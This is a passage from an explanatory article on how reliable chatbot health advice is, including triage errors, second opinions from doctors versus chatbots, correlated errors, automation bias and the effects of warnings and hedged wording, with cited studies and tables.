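The 50% figure, which appears to confirm the original result, understates how cautious the replies were. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical reply was that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the person should check their glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. For the asthma case without test results, the advice was to get care within hours. The scale had no option for "today", so these replies were recorded as "within 24 to 48 hours" and counted as errors. A doctor who reviewed two of them considered both safe and did not agree that the asthma case clearly required an emergency department.

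The 51.6% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail people in an emergency. The rerun doesn't show that the product is safe either, because the researchers couldn't retest ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. In the original data, ChatGPT Health was 80.0% accurate overall on the same 60 basic cases, close to the newer models' 81.8%.

When the models could reply freely, 60% of their replies made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the person still had to check or report. This advice is sensible for someone who has a glucose meter and reads to the end, but someone who takes in only the likely explanation could be falsely reassured, as the man with double vision was.

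### Emergencies and newer chatbots

Chatbots missed a smaller share of emergencies in tests from later in 2026, although those tests used different cases. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). Fifty described situations that required an ambulance or an immediate trip to an emergency department. ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4 of these as less urgent than they were, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 and Grok 4.1 11.

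Across all 150 questions, specialists who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer also found major safety errors in 3.3% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers, 6.0% of Gemini's and 10.0% of Grok's. A person's risk may therefore depend a good deal on which chatbot they use. It also depends on luck, because the clinical advice sometimes changed when the researchers repeated the questions about ten days later. The advice was consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5 and 84.7% with Grok.

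Two other studies suggest that chatbots are better at recognising emergencies than at recognising problems that can wait. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, from October 2026, six models chose the right level of care in 89% of cases. They generally recognised emergencies, but more often confused problems that could be watched at home with those that needed a routine appointment. Half the cases were emergencies, a far higher share than in ordinary use, so the test gave little weight to this weakness.

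The second study, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of the UK's National Health Service in November 2025. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies. The symptom checker missed one, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness, and recommended a call with a nurse. Both chatbots overstated the urgency of a kidney infection, while the symptom checker got every non-emergency right. Five emergencies are too few to rank the tools, but the symptom checker's error shows that alternatives to chatbots can also miss emergencies.

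### Why ECRI ranked chatbots first

ECRI, an independent US patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among the ten most significant health technology hazards for 2026 (*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*). It placed chatbots ahead of sudden losses of access to hospital computer systems and of substandard medical products. One reason is that regulators do not treat general-purpose chatbots as medical devices, although patients and clinicians use them for medical questions.

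According to *Chatbot caution* in Today's Medical Developments, ECRI also argues that developers have built chatbots to sound confident and always give an answer, even an unreliable one. ECRI reports that chatbots have suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests, promoted poor-quality medical supplies and invented body parts.

The ranking is an expert judgement, not a count of injured patients. ECRI's *Examining the greatest health technology threats of 2026* says the organisation draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests. The ranking covers use by health professionals as well as by people who ask about symptoms at home. It does not apply to ChatGPT Health. Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* notes that ECRI deliberately tested general chatbots and excluded those designed for health.

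### Frightening results and wrong summaries

People who use a search engine are more likely to have the opposite problem of finding too many possible causes, with too little sense of how likely each one is. A page about muscle twitches may list caffeine, tiredness and motor neurone disease one after another, although the first two are common and the third is rare. The reader fixes on the frightening disease and searches for it next, and the results describe it in detail. Health anxiety that grows with online searching is usually called cyberchondria.

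Suppose 10,000 people look up muscle twitches and one of them has motor neurone disease. If one in 20 is worried enough to book an appointment, doctors see about 500 people, at most one of whom has the disease. The others may keep worrying without telling anyone.

But the man with double vision needed the list that frightens those people. A page on the causes of sudden double vision would probably have listed stroke, whether or not he wanted to see it. Chatbots can cause needless alarm too. In Biomedical Odyssey, a Johns Hopkins blog, a doctor in training describes a patient whose chatbot made a dramatic recommendation because of one mildly abnormal test result. The doctor could put the number in context, and also thought the chatbot had done some good by prompting the patient to ask about it.

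AI summaries in search results share some of the chatbots' problems and also contain falsehoods. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (January 2026) recorded inaccurate advice in Google's summaries, including dangerous recommendations for people with cancer and liver disease. Much of the evidence came from an investigation by the Guardian. According to Search Engine Journal, one summary listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which the head of a cancer charity called "completely wrong information". A pap test looks for changes in the cervix, so a woman with symptoms of vaginal cancer and a recent normal result could wrongly conclude that she was safe. The mental health charity Mind warned that some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders could lead people to avoid seeking help.

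The Guardian also found that repeating a search could produce a different summary, which makes such errors hard to report or correct. Its examples don't show how many readers acted on the wrong answers. They also can't show how common wrong answers are, because journalists and charities look for failures. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes a broader analysis, which found that one in nine claims in the summaries lacked support in the cited source. That analysis covered all subjects, not just health, and an unsupported claim can still be true.

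The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that Google's summaries show no warning to seek expert advice when a user first sees medical advice. Google did not deny this, but says its summaries tell people when it is important to seek such advice. The warning is in small print at the end, so a reader who is reassured by the first few lines and stops there will not see it.

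### Why nobody knows how often this happens

Two case reports can't give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and weren't harmed. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that more than 230 million people a week used ChatGPT for health and wellness questions. If one in a million of them suffered serious harm, there would be about 230 cases a week, and hardly any would appear in a medical journal. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) explains why the unpublished cases would be hard to find. When AI guidance harms somebody, no record exists outside the company's platform, users have no way to report it, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences.

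The rate at which a chatbot under-triages emergencies in a test doesn't measure how often people are harmed either. In the illustration below, the 8% comes from Xiao and colleagues' test of ChatGPT-5.5, and the other shares are invented.

| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Describe symptoms to a chatbot | 1,000,000 |
| Have an emergency (1%) | 10,000 |
| Receive advice that is not urgent enough (8%) | 800 |
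| Would have sought care in time, but now delay (half) | 400 |
| Suffer serious harm because of the delay (5%) | 20 |

The same chatbot would give sufficiently urgent advice to 9,200 people with an emergency. If 10% of them would otherwise have stayed at home and now go to hospital, 920 people get care sooner. If delay would have seriously harmed the same 5%, the chatbot prevents about 46 cases of serious harm, more than the 20 it causes. If only 3% would otherwise have stayed at home, it prevents about 14 cases and still causes 20. The balance depends on what people would have done without the chatbot, which nobody has measured. The evidence for both timely rescues and harm is mostly anecdotal, and doctors have little reason to write a case report about a patient who reached hospital in time.

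Chatbot companies already hold part of the data needed to measure how often chatbots understate the urgency of symptoms (under-triage) in real use. With users' consent, they could give researchers a random sample of conversations about symptoms. Clinicians could then judge how urgent each case was, and the resulting rate of under-triage would include the effect of vague questions and follow-up answers. Researchers could use medical records to find out what happened to the users afterwards.

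Hospitals could ask everyone who arrives with a stroke, for example, when the symptoms began and whether they had consulted a chatbot, a search engine, another person or nobody. If chatbots cause delays, people who consulted one should arrive later than others with equally severe symptoms. The comparison would have to account for how the illness began, because someone who has time to type a question probably has milder symptoms at first than someone who collapses.

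## What does a clinician's second opinion add now that chatbots diagnose well?

Both men in those case reports recovered after hospital doctors examined them and found what was wrong. But on many written cases, the leading chatbots now diagnose as well as doctors or better, so greater knowledge can't be the only reason to see a doctor. A doctor's second opinion is useful mainly because doctors can collect facts that the patient never typed, and because they tend to make different mistakes from a chatbot. Their mistakes are less likely to differ if they start from the chatbot's answer.

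### How often a second doctor changes the diagnosis

Most research on second opinions compares one clinician with another. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such et al., 2017) examined 286 patients whose primary care clinicians referred them to the Mayo Clinic, a large US medical centre, in 2009 and 2010. The final diagnosis was the same as the referring clinician's for 36 patients (12.6%), more precise for 188 (65.7%) and distinctly different for 62 (21.7%).

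The last two groups make up 87% of the patients, but a more precise diagnosis isn't a correction. A family doctor who suspects an inflammatory joint disease and sends the patient to a specialist to find out which one hasn't made a mistake. These patients were also harder to diagnose than most. Mayo Clinic says doctors often recommend a second opinion because the symptoms are unusual or the condition is complex. The 21.7% is therefore probably much too high for the everyday complaints that people describe to chatbots.

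Patients who ask for a second opinion themselves get a different diagnosis less often than a different treatment. Best Doctors, a US company, had specialists review the medical records of employees who requested it. According to *Growth in online second opinion services*, 14.8% of 6,791 such reviews changed the diagnosis and 37.4% changed the treatment. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021), a review of 33 studies, found a similar pattern among people with lung cancer, with second opinions differing on the diagnosis for 9% of them and on the treatment for 37%.

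Greenfield and colleagues also report that differences between the two opinions could have had a major impact in up to 58% of cases. That is 53 of the 91 differences found among roughly 190 people with lung cancer, so at most 28% of those patients had a difference that could have had a major impact.

A second opinion that changes a diagnosis doesn't always correct it. Hardeep Singh, who worked on the Best Doctors study, said that the researchers didn't know whether the patients' final diagnoses were right. If two doctors are equally accurate, the second will replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one as often as the reverse. Second doctors usually have some advantage, such as specialist training, more test results or an illness that has had time to show itself, so most changes are probably improvements. The 33 studies show how often doctors disagree, but they give little idea of how much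 patients gain, because none had a comparison group of patients who didn't get a second opinion and none examined whether second opinions had unintended consequences.

### When two sources make the same mistake

Whether a second opinion exposes a mistake depends on how accurate the second source is and how often it goes wrong on the same cases as the first. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the chances that the first and second sources are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in a share *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> of cases. If their errors tend to coincide, the share is larger:

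*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. The formula comes from scoring each source 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both sources are wrong, so the average product is the share of cases that both get wrong. Subtracting *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> from that share leaves the covariance, which measures how much the errors coincide beyond chance. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, which is the square root in the formula, gives *ρ*.

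Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time. These numbers are illustrative.

| Correlation of errors (*ρ*) | Both wrong | Second source right when the first is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |

The second source is 80% accurate in every row, but when the correlation is 0.6 it exposes fewer than a third of the first source's errors.

Doctors' and chatbots' errors are almost unavoidably correlated to some degree, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a software experiment from the 1980s that tested 27 independently written versions of a program a million times each. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Similarly, an unusual illness can mislead both a doctor and a chatbot, though for different reasons. A chatbot may also have learned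 some of doctors' bad habits from the medical text it was trained on.

A second opinion can be useful even when its errors are moderately correlated with those of the first. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example in which a hospital tests a clinician and a model on 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong in 80 cases, the model alone in 60, and both in 15. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 7. They correctly conclude that the hospital can't assume the errors are independent. But the correlation is only about 0.1, and the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong, so using it as a check would expose 84% of the clinician's errors, a rate most hospitals would welcome.

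A second opinion can also help when both sources are wrong, provided they give different answers. Suppose a blood clot is causing a patient's swollen calf. If a chatbot diagnoses a muscle strain and a doctor diagnoses a skin infection, the disagreement at least warns the patient that the cause is unsettled. The patient gets no such warning if both diagnose a strain.

### A second chatbot is a weaker check

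The cheapest second opinion on a chatbot's answer comes from another chatbot, but language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if different companies had made the two models.

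Chatbots agree on wrong answers partly because some wrong options in multiple-choice questions would tempt anyone. Whatever the cause, a person who gets the same wrong answer from two chatbots may still feel reassured.

A larger group of models can have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

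Combining models has worked better for listing possible diagnoses. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), single models included the right diagnosis among their top five in 59.0% of cases on average, while combined lists from three models did so in 75.3%. A second chatbot can therefore help find a cause the first one missed, but it is less useful for confirming an answer because both may make the same mistake.

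Zöller and colleagues (2025) compared these two kinds of second opinion directly in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 2,133 written cases that physicians had diagnosed on an online platform. The models agreed with each other more than they agreed with physicians, especially when both sources were wrong.

A physician can improve a model's diagnoses despite being less accurate overall, if the physician is right on some of the cases the model gets wrong. When a model's list of five diagnoses missed the right one, a single physician had named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. When a physician had missed it, the models named it in 31% to 51% of cases. The physicians were less accurate on average than four of the five models, but adding one physician's diagnoses improved every model's results.

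The published figures also allow a rough estimate of *ρ*. The best model missed the diagnosis in 34% of cases and physicians missed it in 49%, so both would have missed it in about 17% if their errors were unrelated. Both actually missed it in about 24%, which implies a correlation of about 0.3. At that correlation, if each source is wrong 20% of the time, as in the earlier table, the second would be right in 56% of the cases the first got wrong.

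The benefit to patients may be smaller. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues consider the gains they reported an upper limit on those in practice. Newer models also make fewer mistakes, and their remaining mistakes are probably on harder cases, where a doctor may be less able to help.

### When the chatbot diagnoses better than the doctor

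If a chatbot is right more often than a doctor, letting the doctor overrule it could make the final answer worse. Suppose a chatbot is right in about 90% of cases and a doctor with the same information is right in about 80%. A patient who always accepts the doctor's verdict would then get the right answer in about 80% of cases instead of 90%. This is the most serious objection to telling everyone to see a doctor, and recent studies make it plausible that a chatbot can be more accurate than a doctor with the same information.

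*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 model on 76 real cases from an emergency department in Boston. The model and two experienced physicians read the same records at three points in each patient's care and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians, who didn't know which lists came from AI, judged whether each list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

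| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival, when staff first assessed urgency | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After an emergency doctor had seen the patient | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

OpenAI's o1 model did at least as well as both physicians at every stage, and its lead was biggest when the least information was available. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and newer models are probably better.

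The results have limits that matter for a second opinion. In a separate test on written cases, the early version of o1 was about as good as the physicians, and not significantly better, at identifying diagnoses too dangerous to miss. The emergency department test scored diagnoses, but doctors there often have to decide how urgent a case is and what to do first. Brodeur said in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model could get the diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that put the patient at risk.

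Giving doctors a good chatbot does not reliably improve their diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the second group. The physicians who could use it gained almost nothing from it, so they must have ignored or missed much of the useful information it could have provided.

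A newer trial by Everett and colleagues was more favourable. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's output before or after making their own assessment. But doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone.

### What a clinician can find out

The objection is strongest when the doctor and the chatbot have the same information, but they usually don't. In the emergency department study, both physicians were more accurate with the records available on admission (78.9% and 69.7%) than o1 was with those available on arrival (67.1%). For these patients, having more information made up for weaker reasoning. Someone asking a chatbot at home usually has even less information than the staff who first assess a patient in hospital.

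A doctor looking at a swollen calf can compare it with the other leg, ask about recent travel, order a blood test and arrange an ultrasound scan to check whether a clot is blocking the vein. The scan can find a clot even if the patient forgot to mention a long flight, just as a blood test revealed the bromide that the poisoned man didn't mention at first.

New information also makes a clinician less likely to repeat a chatbot's mistakes. A doctor who reads only the description that the patient gave the chatbot lacks the same facts and may make the same mistake. An online consultation in which the doctor replies to a typed message without asking questions may therefore be a fairly poor check on a chatbot. A nurse who measures the patient's oxygen level adds information that neither the chatbot nor that doctor has.

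Access to medical records used to be another clear advantage for clinicians, but the gap is narrowing. TechTarget reports that in early 2026 several companies launched health chatbots that let people upload their records. The records can include past test results and medicines that the person would not think to mention, but not what a clinician could learn today by feeling the person's abdomen or seeing how ill they look.

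Clinicians can also follow a problem over time. An early diagnosis is often a best guess, so a doctor may ask a patient to return in two days if the pain gets worse. Some chatbots can send reminders, but a clinician who sees the patient again can repeat the examination and compare the findings. The same clinician can prescribe a drug, admit the patient or call a surgeon.

Doctors are also responsible for their advice. A patient harmed by careless advice can complain to a regulator or sue, which gives doctors a reason to check the details and keep a record. This risk can also lead them to order tests mainly to protect themselves, so responsibility doesn't always produce better care.

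### Who chooses treatment better?

Some doctors argue that their profession's remaining advantage is in treatment. Parsons, in *Dr. ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, imagines two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each could have surgery or radiation, or wait and have regular tests. One is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment. The other has advanced heart failure, a more immediate threat to his life, so his doctor recommends waiting. A chatbot could list the same options and statistics, but Parsons argues that it would lack a doctor's familiarity with the two men.

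The example shows that the right treatment depends on more than the diagnosis, but it is less convincing as an argument that only a doctor could choose the treatment. The second man could tell a chatbot about his heart failure and his fear of side effects. The doctor's advantage in the example is having known the patient for years, but not every second opinion offers that, since many patients see a doctor who has never met them.

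Test results are mixed. Brodeur and colleagues gave the early version of o1 five written cases about what to do next for a patient, and it scored a median of 89%. In an earlier study of the same cases, physicians scored 34% with their usual resources and 41% with GPT-4. But five cases are very few, and checklist scoring may favour a model that lists every reasonable step over a doctor who notes only the most important ones.

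*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 people in Boston described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent primary care appointment. The researchers took the final diagnoses from the patients' records eight weeks later, and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final one in 90% of cases.

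Evaluators who didn't know the source of each treatment plan found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety between AMIE's plans and the clinicians', but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. For example, a clinician who works in the clinic knows when a medically sound plan calls for three scans and a specialist that can't be arranged that week.

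AMIE had only a typed conversation, while the clinicians also spoke with the patient, in person or by video or phone, and received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses beforehand. On the other hand, the clinic had excluded emergencies, mental health problems and known pregnancies, which may have favored AMIE. The study supports the claim that clinicians' plans were easier to carry out and cheaper, but it doesn't show that they were safer, so it supports a narrower claim than Parsons makes.

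### Asking a chatbot about a doctor's diagnosis

The evidence that doctors can catch a chatbot's mistakes also suggests that a chatbot can catch a doctor's. The models tested by Zöller and colleagues named the right diagnosis in up to half of the cases that a physician had missed. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians also improved the group's accuracy more than adding another physician did.

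A chatbot is most useful as a second opinion after a doctor has done what a chatbot can't. By then the patient may have test results, examination findings and a diagnosis to question. It is worth asking the chatbot what else could cause the symptoms if treatment isn't working, the diagnosis leaves a symptom unexplained or the doctor has recommended a major operation. For people who can't easily see a second doctor, a chatbot may be the only other opinion available.

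A chatbot's answer depends partly on how the patient asks. In the double vision case, ChatGPT could have corrected the doctor's reassurance if the man had asked whether his symptoms might be a stroke. Chatbots can also repeat what a doctor has suggested. Amoei and colleagues report an analysis of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues. When the AI answered after seeing the clinician's list of diagnoses, it repeated every one of them in 48% of cases. When it answered first, its list included all the clinician's diagnoses in only 3%. Some repetition is reasonable because clinicians' suggestions are often good, but a list that repeats them is weak evidence that they are right. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same influence, which can make an AI's advice better or worse.

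Someone who asks "My doctor says this is a pulled muscle, is that right?" may get a less independent answer than someone who lists the symptoms, history and test results and asks what could cause them. The person can mention the doctor's diagnosis afterwards and ask what evidence would count against it.

If a chatbot suggests a new diagnosis, the patient still needs a clinician to investigate it. The suggestion is more useful as a question for the next appointment than as a replacement for the current diagnosis, particularly if acting on it would mean stopping a prescribed medicine.

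### When the doctor sees the chatbot's answer first

A doctor who reads the chatbot's answer before forming an opinion may just accept it. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice and overlook evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

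| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The fall in accuracy doesn't measure how much worse wrong suggestions were than no suggestion, because the right ones may have helped the radiologists on the other mammograms. The researchers also made up the AI system and had it give wrong suggestions unusually often. Still, the radiologists often chose the wrong rating it suggested, even though they could see each image themselves.

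Training in how AI works does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with physicians who had taken 20 hours of AI training. Each physician worked on six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

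According to the medical newsletter AI-Rx, physicians who received some faulty AI advice averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who received only sound advice. The newsletter gives the gap as 14 percentage points, presumably after a statistical adjustment, since the simple difference is 11.6. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the errors lowered accuracy by about 23 points on the other three. Both groups had AI suggestions, so the trial shows the harm done by mistakes in the advice but not whether doctors would do better without AI.

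Explanations may not help doctors resist bad advice from AI. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not fully correct this. In another study it cites, written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

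These were experiments, but similar mistakes happen in practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

A trial in working clinics suggests that doctors don't routinely copy chatbots, which is some reason for optimism. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some consultations had help from a chatbot called PreA and others did not. If doctors had been copying the chatbot, the notes from the two groups should have differed in recognisable ways. But a statistical model could barely tell them apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. However, the trial compared notes across whole groups, so a doctor who followed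 the chatbot on one of its rare mistakes would hardly have affected the result.

AI can improve doctors' average accuracy and still make them worse at catching its mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been without any. A doctor who always copies an accurate chatbot will usually be right, but the second opinion adds nothing for the patient because it repeats every error. In the illustrative table, if reading the chatbot's answer first raised the correlation between the doctor's errors and the chatbot's from 0.2 to 0.6, the doctor would correct 32% of the chatbot's mistakes instead of 64%.

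Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's, or at the same time. None of these trials tested what happens when a patient opens an appointment with "ChatGPT thinks I have a migraine", but doing so could also suggest an answer before the doctor has considered the case. Patients can describe their symptoms first and mention the chatbot once the doctor has given an opinion.

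### When doctor and chatbot disagree

Little research has followed patients who got conflicting advice from a chatbot and a doctor. The closest evidence is an experiment described in Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*. Participants had a mental health consultation with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. During the consultation, Dr. Alex asked an AI system for a second opinion.

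*AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (MDLinx, 2026) reports that participants had more confidence in a doctor's recommendation when an AI agreed with it. When the AI disagreed, they saw the medical question as more uncertain and the doctor as lazier. Both effects appeared only when participants found the doctor, "Dr. Alex", humanlike. They may not apply to a real doctor, or to a patient who consulted the chatbot alone. The result is still a little worrying, because participants apparently thought less of "Dr. Alex" for asking for a check and honestly reporting the disagreement, which is what a careful doctor would do.

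When two doctors disagree, patients often favour the second. Greenfield and colleagues cite an Israeli survey in which 91% of people who had sought a second opinion preferred it to the first. In another survey, 68% said they would change their treatment at least partly if the opinions differed. People who seek a second opinion are often unhappy with the first, so these preferences don't show that the second doctor was right. Someone who turns to a chatbot because they dislike what a doctor said may favour its answer for the same reason.

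Disagreement is useful only if the patient can settle it. In a simplified example of 1,000 cases, a doctor and a chatbot are each wrong 20% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.2, and they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong.

| What the two sources said | Cases | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 672 | 672 |
| Only one right, so they disagree | 256 | depends on how the patient chooses |
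| Both wrong | 72 | 0 |

A patient gets the right answer in 800 of the 1,000 cases by always following the doctor, always following the chatbot, or tossing a coin whenever the two disagree. The second opinion improves on this only if the patient can choose between the two answers better than chance. If a third opinion leads the patient to the right answer in 70% of the disagreements, the total rises to about 851. It can't go above 928, because both sources are wrong in the other 72 cases and the patient has no warning.

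Only about a quarter of these cases would need a third opinion. Zöller and colleagues suggest using doctors' time this way, asking another human expert only when the first doctor and the models disagree or the doctor is unsure. Amoei and colleagues also recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician instead of automatically siding with the first clinician or the AI. Ideally, the second clinician should judge the case before hearing either opinion.

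A missing fact would settle many disagreements without another expert. If a doctor diagnoses a strained calf and a chatbot suggests a clot, the patient can ask whether the doctor considered a clot and what made it unlikely. The doctor may have seen a normal scan that the chatbot didn't have, or may order a scan on learning that the patient recently took a long flight. Either way, the patient learns more from the reasons than from counting how many sources support each diagnosis.

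If the chatbot and the clinician disagree about urgency, the stakes rule favours the more urgent advice when the feared illness is dangerous and could quickly get worse. An emergency department can then give a third opinion and do a scan that may settle the question.

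## What makes people check an answer when they should?

A second opinion helps only people who ask for one. Developers and researchers have tried to prompt more checking with warnings, hedged wording, links, a change of tone and questions for the user. Most of these can lower trust in a chatbot, but lower trust alone doesn't ensure better decisions. In the invented example of 100 chatbot answers, Helen was sceptical of them all and still made worse decisions than Ruth, who believed every one. A useful intervention leads people to accept fewer wrong answers (less overreliance) while still accepting about as many right ones (no increase in underreliance).

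### Warnings about AI

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini show a short standing notice that AI can make mistakes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller warnings do more. Of their 500 US participants, 116 saw only the standard notice. The other 384 first worked through cards that each described one risk, gave an example health conversation and explained what was wrong with the reply. Some got cards about language models in general, and others got cards about health risks. About half also read how the models work, for example that they generate text by probability. Everyone then read the same five health conversations, with replies from GPT-5.2, and rated their trust in AI for health information.

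People who had read the cards rated their trust in AI at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 among those who had seen only the notice. The standardised difference (*d*), which is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, was −0.45. This means a random card reader would trust AI less than a random person from the other group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the cards had no effect. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones (*d* = −0.26). Explaining how the models work made a smaller difference that was not quite statistically significant (*d* = −0.21).

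The cards did not make people surer about when to rely on a chatbot. Their confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the notice alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' comments may explain this, since many resolved to verify important information but rarely said what they would verify or how.

Zhou and colleagues also asked how comfortable people felt using a chatbot and a traditional search engine for five tasks. The table shows how the cards changed people's preference for the chatbot over search.

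| Task | Effect of the cards (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about illnesses, tests and treatments | −0.29 | Yes |
| Managing daily life with a condition or impairment | −0.30 | Yes |
| Therapeutic support for mental health | −0.25 | Not quite |
| Advice on healthy habits | −0.11 | No |
| Company when lonely | −0.07 | No |

Companionship was the only task for which every group preferred the chatbot. The cards mattered most for medical questions and practical help with a condition, where a factual mistake can do real harm, so people didn't turn against chatbots for everything.

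The effect also depended on what people already knew. In the group that saw only the notice, those who did worst on two quiz questions about language models trusted them most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards brought the trust of less-informed people closer to that of better-informed people, but only the better-informed gained confidence. It may be good for people who had misunderstood the technology to lose some confidence. But these comparisons were exploratory, and Zhou and colleagues found nothing in most of the others they tried.

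Nobody in this experiment had to accept or reject an answer, so the lower trust could reflect better judgement or only Helen's kind of suspicion. Every group also saw some kind of warning, so the results can't show whether the standard notice has any effect. The paper cites research in which persistent disclaimers reduced overreliance, with effects that varied by task and user, but a notice under every answer doesn't help people tell which answers to doubt.

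### "I'm not sure, but"

Hedged wording can flag a particular answer as uncertain. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Most participants saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft Copilot's replies and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Half of these answers were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A further 114 people had no AI answers. All participants could search the internet.

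| | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI shown | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| AI, never hedged | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| "I'm not sure" group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| "I'm not sure" group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| "It's not clear" group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| "It's not clear" group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

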